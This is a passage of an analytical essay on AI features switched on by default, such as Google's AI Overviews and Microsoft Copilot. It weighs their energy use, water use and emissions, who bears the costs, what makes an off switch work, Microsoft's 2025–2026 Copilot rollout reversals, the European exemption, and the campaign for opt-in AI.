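The 0.24 Wh figure is also a median, which makes it a poor basis for estimating total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each Gemini model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model handles 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a larger one handles 30% at 1 Wh, and a model that reasons at length handles 10% at 5 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.94 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give about a quarter of the true total. The median is a fair description of a typical prompt, and the researchers chose it because a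 few very demanding prompts can distort an average. Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) notes that Google did not publish the distribution, so outsiders can't calculate the average.

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per ordinary query to large models and 3.91 Wh per long answer, of the kind that reasoning models produce. Their total for a billion ordinary queries implies an average of about 0.56 Wh, before they add an allowance for spare machines and networking.

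More recent figures are scarce. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google still uses its May 2025 figure in its latest environmental reporting, but warns that the number may change as models and users' habits change.

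Nobody appears to have published how much energy an AI Overview uses, so 0.24 Wh is a stand-in. The actual figure could be lower, because Google can use a small model and could reuse an answer when many people search for the same thing. It could also be higher, because the model has to process text from several web pages, and long inputs take more energy.

### Can AI answers in search explain Google's growth?

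Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, which Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, calls the largest growth in the company's history in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Electricity use had risen by 27% the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that data centres account for more than 97% of the total and used 11.8 TWh more than in 2024.

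The climate writer Ketan Joshi, in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, gives the rise as 31 to 43 TWh and argues that people typing prompts into a chatbot cannot account for it:

1. Suppose that AI used only 15% of Google's electricity in 2025, which Joshi considers a very cautious assumption.
2. At 0.24 Wh each, Google would have needed to answer 74.6 billion prompts a day to use that much.
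3. ChatGPT, which Joshi describes as several times more popular than Gemini, received about 2.5 billion a day.
4. Deliberate prompts of the kind Google measured therefore explain very little of its energy use.
5. The cause must lie in how companies deploy AI. Joshi's first example is AI Overviews, which appear "whether users want it or not", but he also blames automated use, video generation and use by businesses.

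The first four steps are persuasive. Even if the average Gemini prompt used four times as much energy as the median, Google would still need nearly 19 billion of them a day. Joshi is probably also right that answers people didn't request outnumber those they did. If 42% of Google searches produce an Overview, there are almost six billion Overviews a day, more than twice ChatGPT's number. If only 13.7% do, there are still nearly two billion, which probably exceeds the number of prompts Gemini received.

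But the calculation that rules out Gemini prompts as the explanation for the 12 TWh rise also makes AI Overviews an unlikely one. At 10 billion searches a day, a common estimate for the leading search engines, an AI answer to every search would use about 0.9 TWh a year, or roughly 7% of the rise. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of answers.

| Searches that get an AI answer | Energy per year at 0.24 Wh | Share of the 12 TWh rise | Energy per answer needed to explain the whole rise |
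|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% of 5 trillion a year | 0.16 TWh | 1% | 17.5 Wh |
| 42% of 5 trillion a year | 0.5 TWh | 4% | 5.7 Wh |
| All of 10 billion a day | 0.9 TWh | 7% | 3.3 Wh |
| All of 5 trillion a year | 1.2 TWh | 10% | 2.4 Wh |

The argument still fails if we assume more searches. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* reports an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion, which would raise the last row to 1.4 TWh. If every one of five trillion searches got an AI answer that used Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh, the total would be 3 TWh, or a quarter of the rise. But the 0.6 Wh figure includes some of the energy for developing models, and Google doesn't show an Overview on every search.

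At 10 billion answers a day, each answer would need to use at least 3.3 Wh to explain the whole rise. This is close to the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023, so Joshi's suspicion of AI Overviews would have looked much stronger then. Today, 3.3 Wh is closer to Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for a long answer from a reasoning model. An Overview is usually a few paragraphs long, and Google has to produce it while someone waits for a page to load.

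The table may also make the explanation look stronger than it is, because it treats all the energy as new in 2025. Google was already showing Overviews in 2024, though in far fewer countries. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 over the year to May 2025. If Overviews became more efficient at the same rate, Google would have had to produce 33 times as many to keep their total energy use the same.

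Google also runs AI unasked in Gmail, Docs and its phone software. These features add to its energy use, but short pieces of automatic text are probably a minor cause of the rise. At 0.24 Wh per answer, Google would need 137 billion additional answers a day to explain it, or about 17 for every person alive.

#### Other candidates

Training is one of the more likely causes. It includes the final run and the experiments and abandoned models that precede a release. Ostrovsky cites estimates that final runs at three other AI companies took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development.

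Google also rents computers to other businesses, so its electricity bill includes computing that it doesn't choose to run. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, and so does running agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked the 1,138 prompts he gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over eight weeks in 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* describes his results as evidence that agents are "a different story" from typical prompts.

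Some of the growth has little to do with language models. Google attributed part of its 2024 increase to its cloud business, ordinary search and YouTube, in a report on that year quoted by the environmental blog Bioterra (2025).

Google could settle the question by publishing its electricity use for 2024 and 2025 divided between search, the Gemini app, training, cloud customers and YouTube. To test the claim about defaults, it would also have to publish the number of AI Overviews it generated and their average energy use, because multiplying that number by a median wouldn't give the total. None of these figures is public. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* confirms a single total for Google's parent company, 44.0 TWh of energy including fuels, and breaks down emissions by region but not by product. Google has a commercial reason not to publish a breakdown by product,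 because rivals could use it to estimate Google's costs.

### Efficiency and the rebound argument

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, think better efficiency can keep the energy used to answer queries manageable. They calculate that 10 billion ordinary queries a day would use about 1.2 TWh a year with modest efficiency improvements, or about 2.7 TWh without them. The lower figure is under 3% of the energy Google used in 2025. If one query in ten needed a long answer, the total would be 2.9 TWh with the improvements, or 6.2 TWh without them.

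They expect larger savings to follow, because better models, better management of the machines and better chips could together cut the energy per query to between an eighth and a twentieth of its present level. They also note that earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use were much too high. In 1999 one forecaster warned that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres reached only about 2%.

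Critics reply that savings per answer don't necessarily reduce total energy use. A rebound effect occurs when people respond to a more efficient technology by using more of it. For example, if a company halves the energy per answer but then shows three times as many answers, total energy use rises by 50%.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to built-in assistants. When answers become cheaper to produce, companies can afford to add them to search engines, office programs and phones, and each addition looks small by itself. Making AI search the default raises the energy used by ordinary searches. Gujral and colleagues want anyone who claims that efficiency makes AI sustainable to show where the savings went and prove that the total fell. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an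 assessment for the German Informatics Society, also lists rebound effects among the ways AI's environmental harm can grow.

Oviedo and colleagues mainly describe the third term of the formula, while the rebound argument is that a fall in that term causes a rise in the second. Both could be right, and Oviedo and colleagues themselves warn that efficiency gains may lead to more use and longer answers.

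The history of AI search fits the rebound argument. Scientific American's *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 50-word AI answers to half of all queries could cost Google $6 billion a year. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the machine costs of such answers had fallen by 80% since the company first tested them. Google then extended AI answers to most of the world.

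A 33-fold fall in energy use, to 0.24 Wh, implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. If an AI Overview had used that much, showing one on 42% of searches would have taken about 17 TWh a year, more than half of all the electricity Google used in 2024. Google could hardly have made AI answers the default at that level. Overviews probably used less than this even then, because they probably ran on a smaller model, but the fall in energy use per answer almost certainly made the default easier to adopt.

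None of this measures the size of the rebound, because that would require knowing how much AI Google would have deployed if producing answers had not become more efficient. Google's claims have the same problem. Brandt writes that the company's carbon footprint would have been five times larger without its efficiency measures and clean energy purchases. That comparison is useful only if Google would have done about as much computing with less efficient machines, and according to the rebound argument it would have done less.

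Greater use of AI is easier to justify when people choose it. If cheaper answers lead people to ask more questions, they presumably get something for the extra energy. When the company makes that choice for them, the number of answers can grow without anyone wanting more.

### Telling people what AI uses

People might choose more economical tools if they knew how much energy each one used. *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI* (2026), by Dennis Zhang and Xiaoyang Long, describes an experiment on this question. Participants received common tasks, such as checking the weather, doing a sum, translating something and fixing a piece of code. They chose how they would handle each task, with options ranging from no AI to an agent, and ranked the options by energy use and cost. Zhang and Long then told them the type of task, the recommended level of AI, and roughly how the options compared on both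 measures.

According to Zhang and Long, participants knew little about the differences in energy use at first. After seeing the information, they were more willing to use a search engine, a calculator or a small model for simple tasks, but still chose powerful models for hard ones.

This is weak evidence. The paper is a draft dated May 2026 that gives neither the size of the effect nor the number of participants, whom it describes only as "a high-quality subject pool". In places it reads like a plan, with phrases such as "our expected empirical results" and predictions about where the effect "should be largest". Even if the results hold up, the participants received a recommendation along with the energy figures, so they may have been following advice. They were also only saying what they would do, with no work to finish.

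Zhang and Long's estimate of how often people use more AI than they need has also changed. They had an AI model sort 10,000 public chatbot conversations by the simplest tool that would have been enough. In the draft, 41.8% needed no language model or only a small one. The figure is about 15% on AI Sustainability Research's *AI Over-Compute*, a later page from the same project. The page estimates that matching each task to a suitable tool would save 28.8% of the energy, but it doesn't mention the experiment with users.

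The draft's more useful part is its proposal for a field experiment. One group would use AI as usual, a second would see its energy use and cost, a third would also get a recommendation, and a fourth would find the less demanding option already selected, with an easy way to change it. Zhang and Long would divide the energy used, including any used to redo bad answers, by the number of tasks completed successfully, so a failed answer would raise the energy per task even if it took little energy to produce.

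By the same measure, unrequested answers use a lot of energy for what they achieve. If an Overview uses 0.24 Wh and helps one searcher in ten, each useful answer takes 2.4 Wh.

Telling searchers how much energy those answers use can do little to reduce it. Zhang and Long's participants had a choice to make, but searchers get an Overview without choosing to. Google would already have used the energy by the time a label showed the amount. A label would be more useful on a button that people press to get the answer, or in front of the managers who decide where the model runs.

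### Who pays

The company pays for the electricity first, but short answers use too little to discourage it much. Answering five trillion searches a year with AI would cost Google about $120 million in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (a thousand watt-hours). Ostrovsky notes that energy is cheap compared with the chips. The full cost of producing answers gives companies a stronger reason for restraint, but that reason weakens each time they make answers cheaper.

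Companies may pass some of the electricity cost to subscribers. Microsoft and Google raised subscription prices when they added their assistants, but neither has said how much of the increase paid for computing, let alone electricity. People who use a free search engine pay nothing directly.

Other electricity customers may pay too, although the evidence is mixed. Data centres can raise bills if a utility has to build new lines and power stations and spreads the cost across all its customers. They can also lower bills by sharing the cost of a network that already has room for them. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that American states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average prices. In states with many data centres, such as Virginia, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

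In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some observers instead blame poor forecasts by the regional grid operator. Brandt writes that Google arranges its energy deals to cover all the costs of the power it uses. Even so, a large buyer can raise the market price for everyone else.

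Data centres can harm people who live nearby. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power the data centre where it trained its Grok 4 model. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. This shows the harm a hurried expansion can do, but it isn't evidence about unrequested answers, since xAI built the site for training. Many data centres are far from towns or take their power from the grid.

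Water use is another local effect. Axios reports that Google's consumption rose by 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. At that rate, answering each of five trillion searches would use about 340 million gallons, around 3% of Google's total. Whether that matters depends on where Google takes the water, because use that is low on average worldwide can still strain supplies in a town short of water.

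The greenhouse gases harm everyone. Google's reported emissions depend heavily on how accountants treat its clean energy contracts. Ernst & Young's report gives 15.1 million tonnes for the electricity and other energy Google's parent bought in 2025, based on the local grids, but only 2.8 million after counting clean energy purchases. The lower figure is fair to the extent that the purchases led to wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist. Making the hardware adds more emissions, and Brandt reports that supply chain emissions grew by 25% in 2025, largely because of new AI equipment.

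### A small cost per person and a large total

AI answers to ten searches a day use less than 0.9 kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as an average American household uses in 45 minutes. But AI answers to five trillion searches use 1.2 terawatt-hours, enough to power about 113,000 such households for a year.

Total energy use is the relevant figure for choosing a default. Someone searching can reasonably ignore the 0.24 Wh that one answer uses, but Google is deciding about trillions of answers, so it can't excuse the default by saying that each one uses little.

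The default is justified if the average answer does more good than harm. A large total doesn't show otherwise, because the benefits add up across the same searches. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 0.24 Wh answer costs about 0.0024 cents. At the average emissions of the grids Google used in 2024, the answer causes about 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. If each tonne does $200 of damage, that adds 0.0017 cents, for a total of roughly 0.004 cents.

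If a reader's time is worth $20 an hour, the three seconds lost on an unwanted summary cost about 400 times as much as the energy used to produce it. A summary makes up for its electricity and emissions if it saves a full minute for one reader in 8,000. If an answer used 3.3 Wh, it would have to save a minute for about one reader in 600.

These calculations leave out the cost of the chips and the harm to people near data centres, and $200 a tonne may be too low. But the figures would have to be off by a factor of hundreds for energy to matter as much as attention. Wasted time is therefore a better objection than energy use to showing short text answers by default. Energy use can be the deciding objection only when hardly anyone benefits, such as when a program writes a summary in a closed panel that almost nobody opens.

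Energy use matters more when a default starts a larger task. *AI Over-Compute* assumes that an agent working through long documents may use 40 Wh or more per task. At 40 Wh, the electricity and emissions cost about 0.7 cents, and one run in 50 would have to save someone a minute to offset that cost. An agent that checked a person's inbox every hour would run 24 times a day, including while the person slept. Beignon and colleagues' environmental objection to AI defaults therefore applies more strongly to an agent that starts by itself than to a paragraph above the search results.

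## Refusal: what counts as a working off switch

People who object to a built-in assistant, whether for the time it wastes or the power it uses, need a way to refuse it, and many products have one. Word, for example, has a checkbox that turns Copilot off, as Morgan explains. Some of the Which? members who ask how to remove Copilot have presumably not found the checkbox. Others may have cleared it in Word and then found Copilot still on in Excel.

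### Five conditions

An off switch works if it meets five conditions:

1. People can find it in the ordinary settings without looking up instructions.
2. It covers every AI feature in the product, including those the company adds later.
3. It stops the model from running and doesn't just hide the result.
4. It stays off after updates.
5. Refusing costs users nothing else they had before, such as another feature or a lower price.

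Not every user needs all five conditions. Hiding a button is enough for someone who only finds it distracting, but a lawyer with confidential files needs the model to stop reading them. Users can check most of the conditions themselves, but they can't tell whether the model has stopped, because the screen looks the same whether a data centre produced an answer that the program then hid or produced no answer at all.

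The table ranks the forms of control that companies offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Example | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | Meta AI in WhatsApp | The button stays |
| Hiding | Taking Copilot off Word's toolbar | Copilot can still appear on a right-click |
| Administrator only | Automatic installation of the Copilot app | The employer decides |
| Separate switches | Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | One switch per program, on each computer |
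| One lasting switch | Firefox's AI controls | A single decision |
| Opt-in | Recall in Windows | Nothing to refuse |

Administrator-only control is hard to rank because it can give an employer full control and the employee none. An employee in that position would be better off with a way to hide the button. Opt-in ranks highest only if the company doesn't keep prompting people to turn the feature on. A feature that is off but advertised in a weekly pop-up can be more trouble than one that people turn off once.

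Office has plenty of controls for turning off Copilot, but no good one. Windows Latest (2026) describes them as scattered across two administrator tools, the privacy settings and the individual programs. The checkbox works in only one program on one computer. Outlook's switch is in a different place, and in June the older Outlook for Windows had no switch and no date for getting one. A privacy setting for features that analyse a user's content should block Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but it also removes other features, such as Outlook's suggested replies. Neither the checkbox nor the privacy setting lowers the price, and home subscribers need the Classic plan to pay less.

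### Current products

According to the Mexican guide *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (Medina, 2026), WhatsApp still had no way to remove or turn off Meta AI in late November. People who have already used the assistant can delete their conversations in two steps. Deleting the chat clears it from the phone, and typing /reset-all-ais clears the copy that Meta AI keeps.

Users can keep Meta AI from running more easily than they can keep it out of sight. It reads only what people send it and the group messages that mention it, so it does almost no computation for someone who never writes to it. The main risks are tapping its suggestion in the search bar by mistake and being in a group where another member brings it in.

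*WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* (Mendes, 2026) reports that WhatsApp gave parents more ways to restrict Meta AI on teenagers' accounts at the end of September. Meta can therefore probably restrict the assistant account by account. If so, adults lack an off switch because Meta decided not to give them one, not because it would be hard to build.

Google's AI Overviews had no off switch by mid-2026 either. When the technology writer David Pogue asked why for *Rise Up, People! Make AI Optional!*, published in his newsletter, pogueman, a Google spokesperson replied that people "love our AI experiences". The spokesperson pointed to a "Web" filter that shows only links, and said people use it for a tiny fraction of searches. Pogue objects that the filter is in a menu called "More" and that people can choose it only after they have searched, when the model has already written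 the Overview. Low use of the filter is therefore weak evidence of what people want, as is low use of any alternative to a default.

Adding "-ai" to a query prevents the Overview, and some people use a browser extension that does much the same thing automatically. But a minus sign makes Google leave out pages containing the word that follows it, so the trick is useless for finding news about AI. Google does offer websites a lasting way to opt out of Overviews.

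Apple Intelligence has a single switch in the phone's settings. Owners at first had to turn it on themselves, as Android Authority's *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* says, but Apple later turned it on through software updates. In early 2025, some owners reported that an update had turned it back on after they had switched it off. The switch controls only the features Apple markets under that name. Autocorrect also uses machine learning but keeps working when the switch is off, which is presumably what most people want.

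Firefox comes closest to meeting all five conditions. In February 2026 its maker, Mozilla, added a page of AI controls with one switch that blocks present and future AI features, and promised that the choice would survive updates. Accounts of the default settings differ. Android Authority calls Firefox's AI features opt-in, while a reader of Pogue's newsletter recalls complaints that people had to turn the block on themselves. Both can be right if the features don't run until someone clicks them but their buttons are visible from the start.

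Ecosia, a search engine that funds tree planting, turns AI on by default but lets people switch off both its overviews and its chatbot with one setting. Ecosia's *You can now choose AI-free search* explains that the setting is in the user's profile, under "AI-free searching". DuckDuckGo also lets people turn its AI features off, and has a separate start page where they are already off. According to Android Authority, Google suggested DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted search without AI.

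The next table applies the five conditions to the best control each product offers. It leaves out WhatsApp, which has no switch to test.

| Control | Easy to find | Covers all AI features | Stops the model | Survives updates | Costs nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ai" in a Google search | No | No | Probably | No, it lasts for one search | Some results |
| Copilot checkbox in Office | Partly | No | Probably | Not known | The higher price remains |
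| Apple Intelligence switch | Yes | Those under that name | Probably | Not always | Yes |
| Firefox's AI controls | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mozilla says so | Page translation, unless the user exempts it |
| Ecosia's AI-free setting | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not known | Yes |

### Copilot in Windows, 2025–2026

Microsoft has added and removed ways to access Copilot so often that it is hard to tell its direction from any one announcement. On 12 September 2025 it told administrators that it would start installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on business computers in October, but it later postponed the start to early December.

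On 16 March 2026 Microsoft announced that it had "temporarily disabled" the installations. The app stayed on computers that already had it, and Microsoft advised administrators who wanted it elsewhere to install it with their own tools. Four days later Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, promised in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points". He presented this, along with a movable taskbar and less disruptive updates, as a response to months of feedback.

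In April Microsoft made the separate Copilot app for consumers easier to remove. Administrators could have Windows delete it automatically, but Techzine's *Microsoft resumes automatic rollout of Copilot on PCs* explains that this works only if the computer also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the employee didn't install the app, and nobody has used it for 28 days. If accidental openings count as use, the last condition could leave many unwanted copies installed. If the chance of opening the app by accident were 2% each day, 43% of people who never meant to open it would do so within 28 days and prevent its automatic removal.

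In June, Microsoft resumed automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, with installation on by default as before. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* dates the first phase to 4 June, and Microsoft expected to finish by mid-July. Microsoft had already offered administrators an opt-out in the earlier version of its notice, although Windows Latest presents the opt-out as new.

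In August Microsoft withdrew Ask Copilot, which let people replace the search box on the Windows taskbar with one that could also send questions to the assistant. Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary and partly to "incorporate your feedback", but Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* notes that it didn't say which feedback. The feature was optional and only a small group of testers had it, so its removal did little for people who were tired of Copilot.

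In September, Microsoft announced that it would also remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list. In October, it said it was retiring Copilot options for files in OneDrive, its cloud storage service, including options to summarise and compare them. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reports that these options will disappear from the right-click menu for files.

Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) describes Microsoft's merger of its home and business Copilot apps. Most people would get the new app automatically, from mid-August on the web and mid-September on Windows and Macs, though some phone users had to download it. The app keeps work and personal data apart and gives each account a different background colour, but having both in one place makes it easier to paste company material into a personal chat. The merger didn't change Copilot inside Word,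 Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook.

The desktop version launched on 25 September with chat, programming and agents in one place (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features*). Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, calls the unified assistant the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy. By November it contained Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft was therefore removing small entry points while building a much larger one, so the removals did not necessarily make Copilot easier to refuse.

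#### A technical fault or angry users?

Reports differ on why Microsoft paused the installations in March. Microsoft gave no reason in its notice to administrators, but on two support pages, including its deployment instructions, it blamed "a technical issue". Neowin repeats that explanation. An earlier Windows Latest article links the pause to heavy criticism and describes Microsoft as in "damage control mode". Techzine mentions both explanations.

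Davuluri made his promise the same week, which fits the second explanation, but Microsoft's actions fit the first. During the pause, it told administrators how to install the app by other means, which would be odd if it had concluded that customers didn't want it. Three months later it resumed with the same default. Microsoft also lists an error in its FAQ that makes the installer fail, though it doesn't connect this with the pause.

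Microsoft has never described the fault, so nobody outside the company can confirm it. It's also possible that a fault stopped the installations and the complaints made Microsoft less eager to restart them. If users' anger did cause the pause, it changed the policy only briefly.

### What made Microsoft change course

Microsoft says it made its March promise because of complaints, and ITPro also describes the promise as a response to customer pushback. Davuluri had already met a hostile response in November 2025, when he wrote that Windows was becoming an "agentic OS", one in which AI carries out tasks. The complaints very likely had some effect, but Microsoft mostly gave up things that mattered little to it, such as a button in the Snipping Tool or a feature still in testing. It did not give people a simple way to remove Copilot from all the Office programs at once.

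Low use of particular features is a more plausible reason than weak sales for Microsoft to scale back Copilot. Few people would miss a menu option that hardly anyone chose, and removing it makes the rest of Copilot easier to understand. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* attributes the April update, which let people uninstall the Copilot app, to weak sales. The connection is looser than the headline suggests, because the 3.3% was the share of business subscriptions with a paid Copilot licence in January, whereas the update let home users remove a free app. Paid seats then doubled by July, and Microsoft still went on removing buttons in the autumn.

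Losing customers to rivals is probably a bigger threat in search than in office software, because trying DuckDuckGo takes a minute, while leaving Windows or Word can mean replacing programs and converting years of files. Google still has not added an off switch. Its spokesperson told Pogue that people were coming back to Search more, and if that is right, Google has little reason to worry about the few who leave.

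A small company has more to gain from users who don't want AI. If 1% of Google's users left over AI and all went to one small competitor, the loss would barely affect Google, but the competitor might double in size. This helps explain why Firefox, Ecosia and DuckDuckGo have the best off switches. Obsidian, a note-taking program, goes further by leaving AI out unless people install an add-on. Proton, which sells private email, has a chatbot that can't read a user's messages by default, so anyone who wants help with an email has to paste it in. That protects the user's data but gives up the convenience that makes a built-in assistant useful.

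Android Authority predicts that the absence of AI will become a selling point, as the absence of advertising did for YouTube and Netflix. The comparison works well for demand but less well for price, because a company that removes advertisements loses income and has to charge users to replace it, while one that leaves out AI saves the cost of inference. An AI-free version should therefore be cheaper, as Microsoft's Classic plan is.

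### The European exemption

The clearest evidence that law makes a difference is that Microsoft never automatically installed the Copilot app for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A business in Dover gets the app unless its administrator opts out, while one in Calais gets it only if somebody decides to install it. People in the two towns presumably find Copilot about equally useful or annoying, and they have the same rival products to choose from, so complaints, sales and competition can't easily explain a difference that follows a legal border.

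Microsoft doesn't name the rule behind the exemption in its notices or support pages, and press reports contradict one another. OSnews' *Microsoft to force-install Copilot onto Windows PCs with Office 365 installed* attributes the exemption to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Gadget Review's *Microsoft Is Force-Installing Its Copilot App on Windows 11… Again* attributes it to competition law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Neither cites a statement from Microsoft.

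The Digital Markets Act isn't an obvious explanation for the Copilot exemption. The Act sets rules for certain services of very large technology companies, which the European Commission designates one by one. Microsoft's compliance website lists Windows and LinkedIn as designated services, but not Microsoft 365. Microsoft's report on Windows also says that the features it changed to comply with the Act depend on the region chosen when someone sets up the PC. The Copilot exemption depends instead on where the customer's organisation is based, so an American company's laptop in France can get the app automatically, but a French company's laptop in the United States can't. The Act could still have made Microsoft cautious, because the app is installed on Windows.

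The Digital Services Act is a less likely explanation, since its rule against manipulative design applies to online platforms. Data protection law doesn't explain much either, because European customers can install the same app themselves, so Microsoft evidently considers it lawful to run there.

Ordinary competition law is the best match. Microsoft used to include Teams in its office packages for businesses, and the European Commission provisionally found that this was an illegal tie by a company that dominated the market for online office software. *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* records that the case ended on 12 September 2025, when the Commission accepted promises from Microsoft. Microsoft published its first notice about installing the Copilot app the same day. Adding another Microsoft app to the same programs, for the same business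 customers, would have invited the same accusation.

This evidence is circumstantial. The Commission's decision was about Teams, and the shared date may be a coincidence. It is also possible that no particular rule forbade Microsoft's plan and the company only wanted to avoid an argument. If so, the Commission changed the default for every business customer in the EEA without having to bring a case about Copilot.

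The exemption covers only one app, though, and people in Europe still find Copilot buttons inside Word. The Commission's order about WhatsApp was also narrow, since it left Meta AI in place. Competition law protects rivals' access to customers, and an off switch is at most a by-product. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft's business software may soon test how far competition law can go. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that the three earlier cases, two about Google and one about Apple, all ended with a finding of strategic market status.

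### The campaign for opt-in

Sheila Morovati, who runs Habits of Waste, a small environmental charity in Los Angeles, wants companies to leave AI features off until someone asks for them. Her campaign, Opt-In AI, provides a ready-written email that her team of four forwards to technology companies. Morovati told Pogue that the default should be "the most sustainable and least annoying option", and that people who want the tools could still turn them on. She would accept an off switch as a minimum, but argues that opting out works less well than opting in. The evidence on defaults supports her on one point, that opt-in would leave far fewer people with features they don't want.

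Morovati's model is her earlier campaign about plastic cutlery. Restaurants used to put it in every takeaway order, although most customers ate at home and threw it away. She persuaded Uber, Grubhub, Postmates and DoorDash to add a tick box for cutlery to their apps and leave it unticked by default. Pogue credits her with saving 2.5 billion packs a year, or about 25 tonnes of plastic. The two figures can't both be right, because each pack would then weigh a hundredth of a gram, but the change was clearly large.

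The cutlery case resembles AI Overviews in some ways. Each fork or answer costs very little, the supplier provides it to everyone because that is simpler than asking, and many people have no use for it. But customers know what a fork is for and whether they have one at home, while they may not know what an assistant could do for them. Restaurants also saved money by packing less cutlery. Google believes AI brings people back to its search engine, so it has a commercial reason, which the delivery companies lacked, to resist a similar change.

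The environmental argument is weaker than the campaign suggests, at least for short text answers, where wasted attention matters far more than electricity use. The International Energy Agency projects that all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, will use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, but Pogue supports the argument by attributing that whole amount to AI. An opt-in rule would do more good if it started with agents and video.

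#### Would people miss useful features?

The main objection to opt-in, raised by companies, is that people can't want a feature they have never come across. This objection is strong if opt-in means an unticked box deep in the settings.

The delivery apps changed the default but avoided that problem by putting the cutlery box in the order form, where every customer could see it. A closed panel on a search page, or an ordinary button in Word, would likewise leave an assistant off by default while keeping the option visible.

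Opt-in works less well for features that have to run in the background. A scam warning is useful mostly to people who don't suspect a scam, and they would never press a button to ask for one. Turning such a feature on by default can be justified if nearly everyone would want it and mistakes do little harm, but it is hard to justify automatically summarizing an email the user was about to read.

#### What should an "AI" switch turn off?

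The other objection is that nobody can say exactly what an AI switch should cover. Spam filters and many spelling checkers use machine learning, and a switch that turned off everything that uses it would let spam into people's inboxes. The more a switch covers, the more likely it is to remove something people already had. The requirement that it cover every AI feature therefore conflicts with the requirement that people who refuse AI lose nothing else. Office's privacy setting and Firefox's page translation are both examples of this conflict.

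A company could define AI by its label, so that the off switch covers whatever it sells as AI. But it could then exempt a feature by renaming it, as Microsoft renamed Copilot in Notepad "writing tools". Defining AI as software that generates text or images is harder to evade. This definition excludes spam filters, but it would cover translation and perhaps automatic picture descriptions for blind users.

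Beignon and colleagues chose examples in which AI features were added to products that used to work without generative AI. Their rule suggests a more practical scope for an off switch. Turning off only those features would put the product back roughly as it was, with its spam filter still on, which is what most people who complain seem to want. The rule will become less useful over time, because someone who first opens Word in 2030 will have no earlier version to go back to.

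No definition of what an off switch should cover will suit everybody, so a good switch also needs exceptions. An Android Authority writer doesn't want AI in the program he drafts in, but relies on it to track down half-remembered idioms. Firefox lists the features its switch covers and lets people keep the ones they choose, so they don't have to agree with Mozilla about what belongs on the list.
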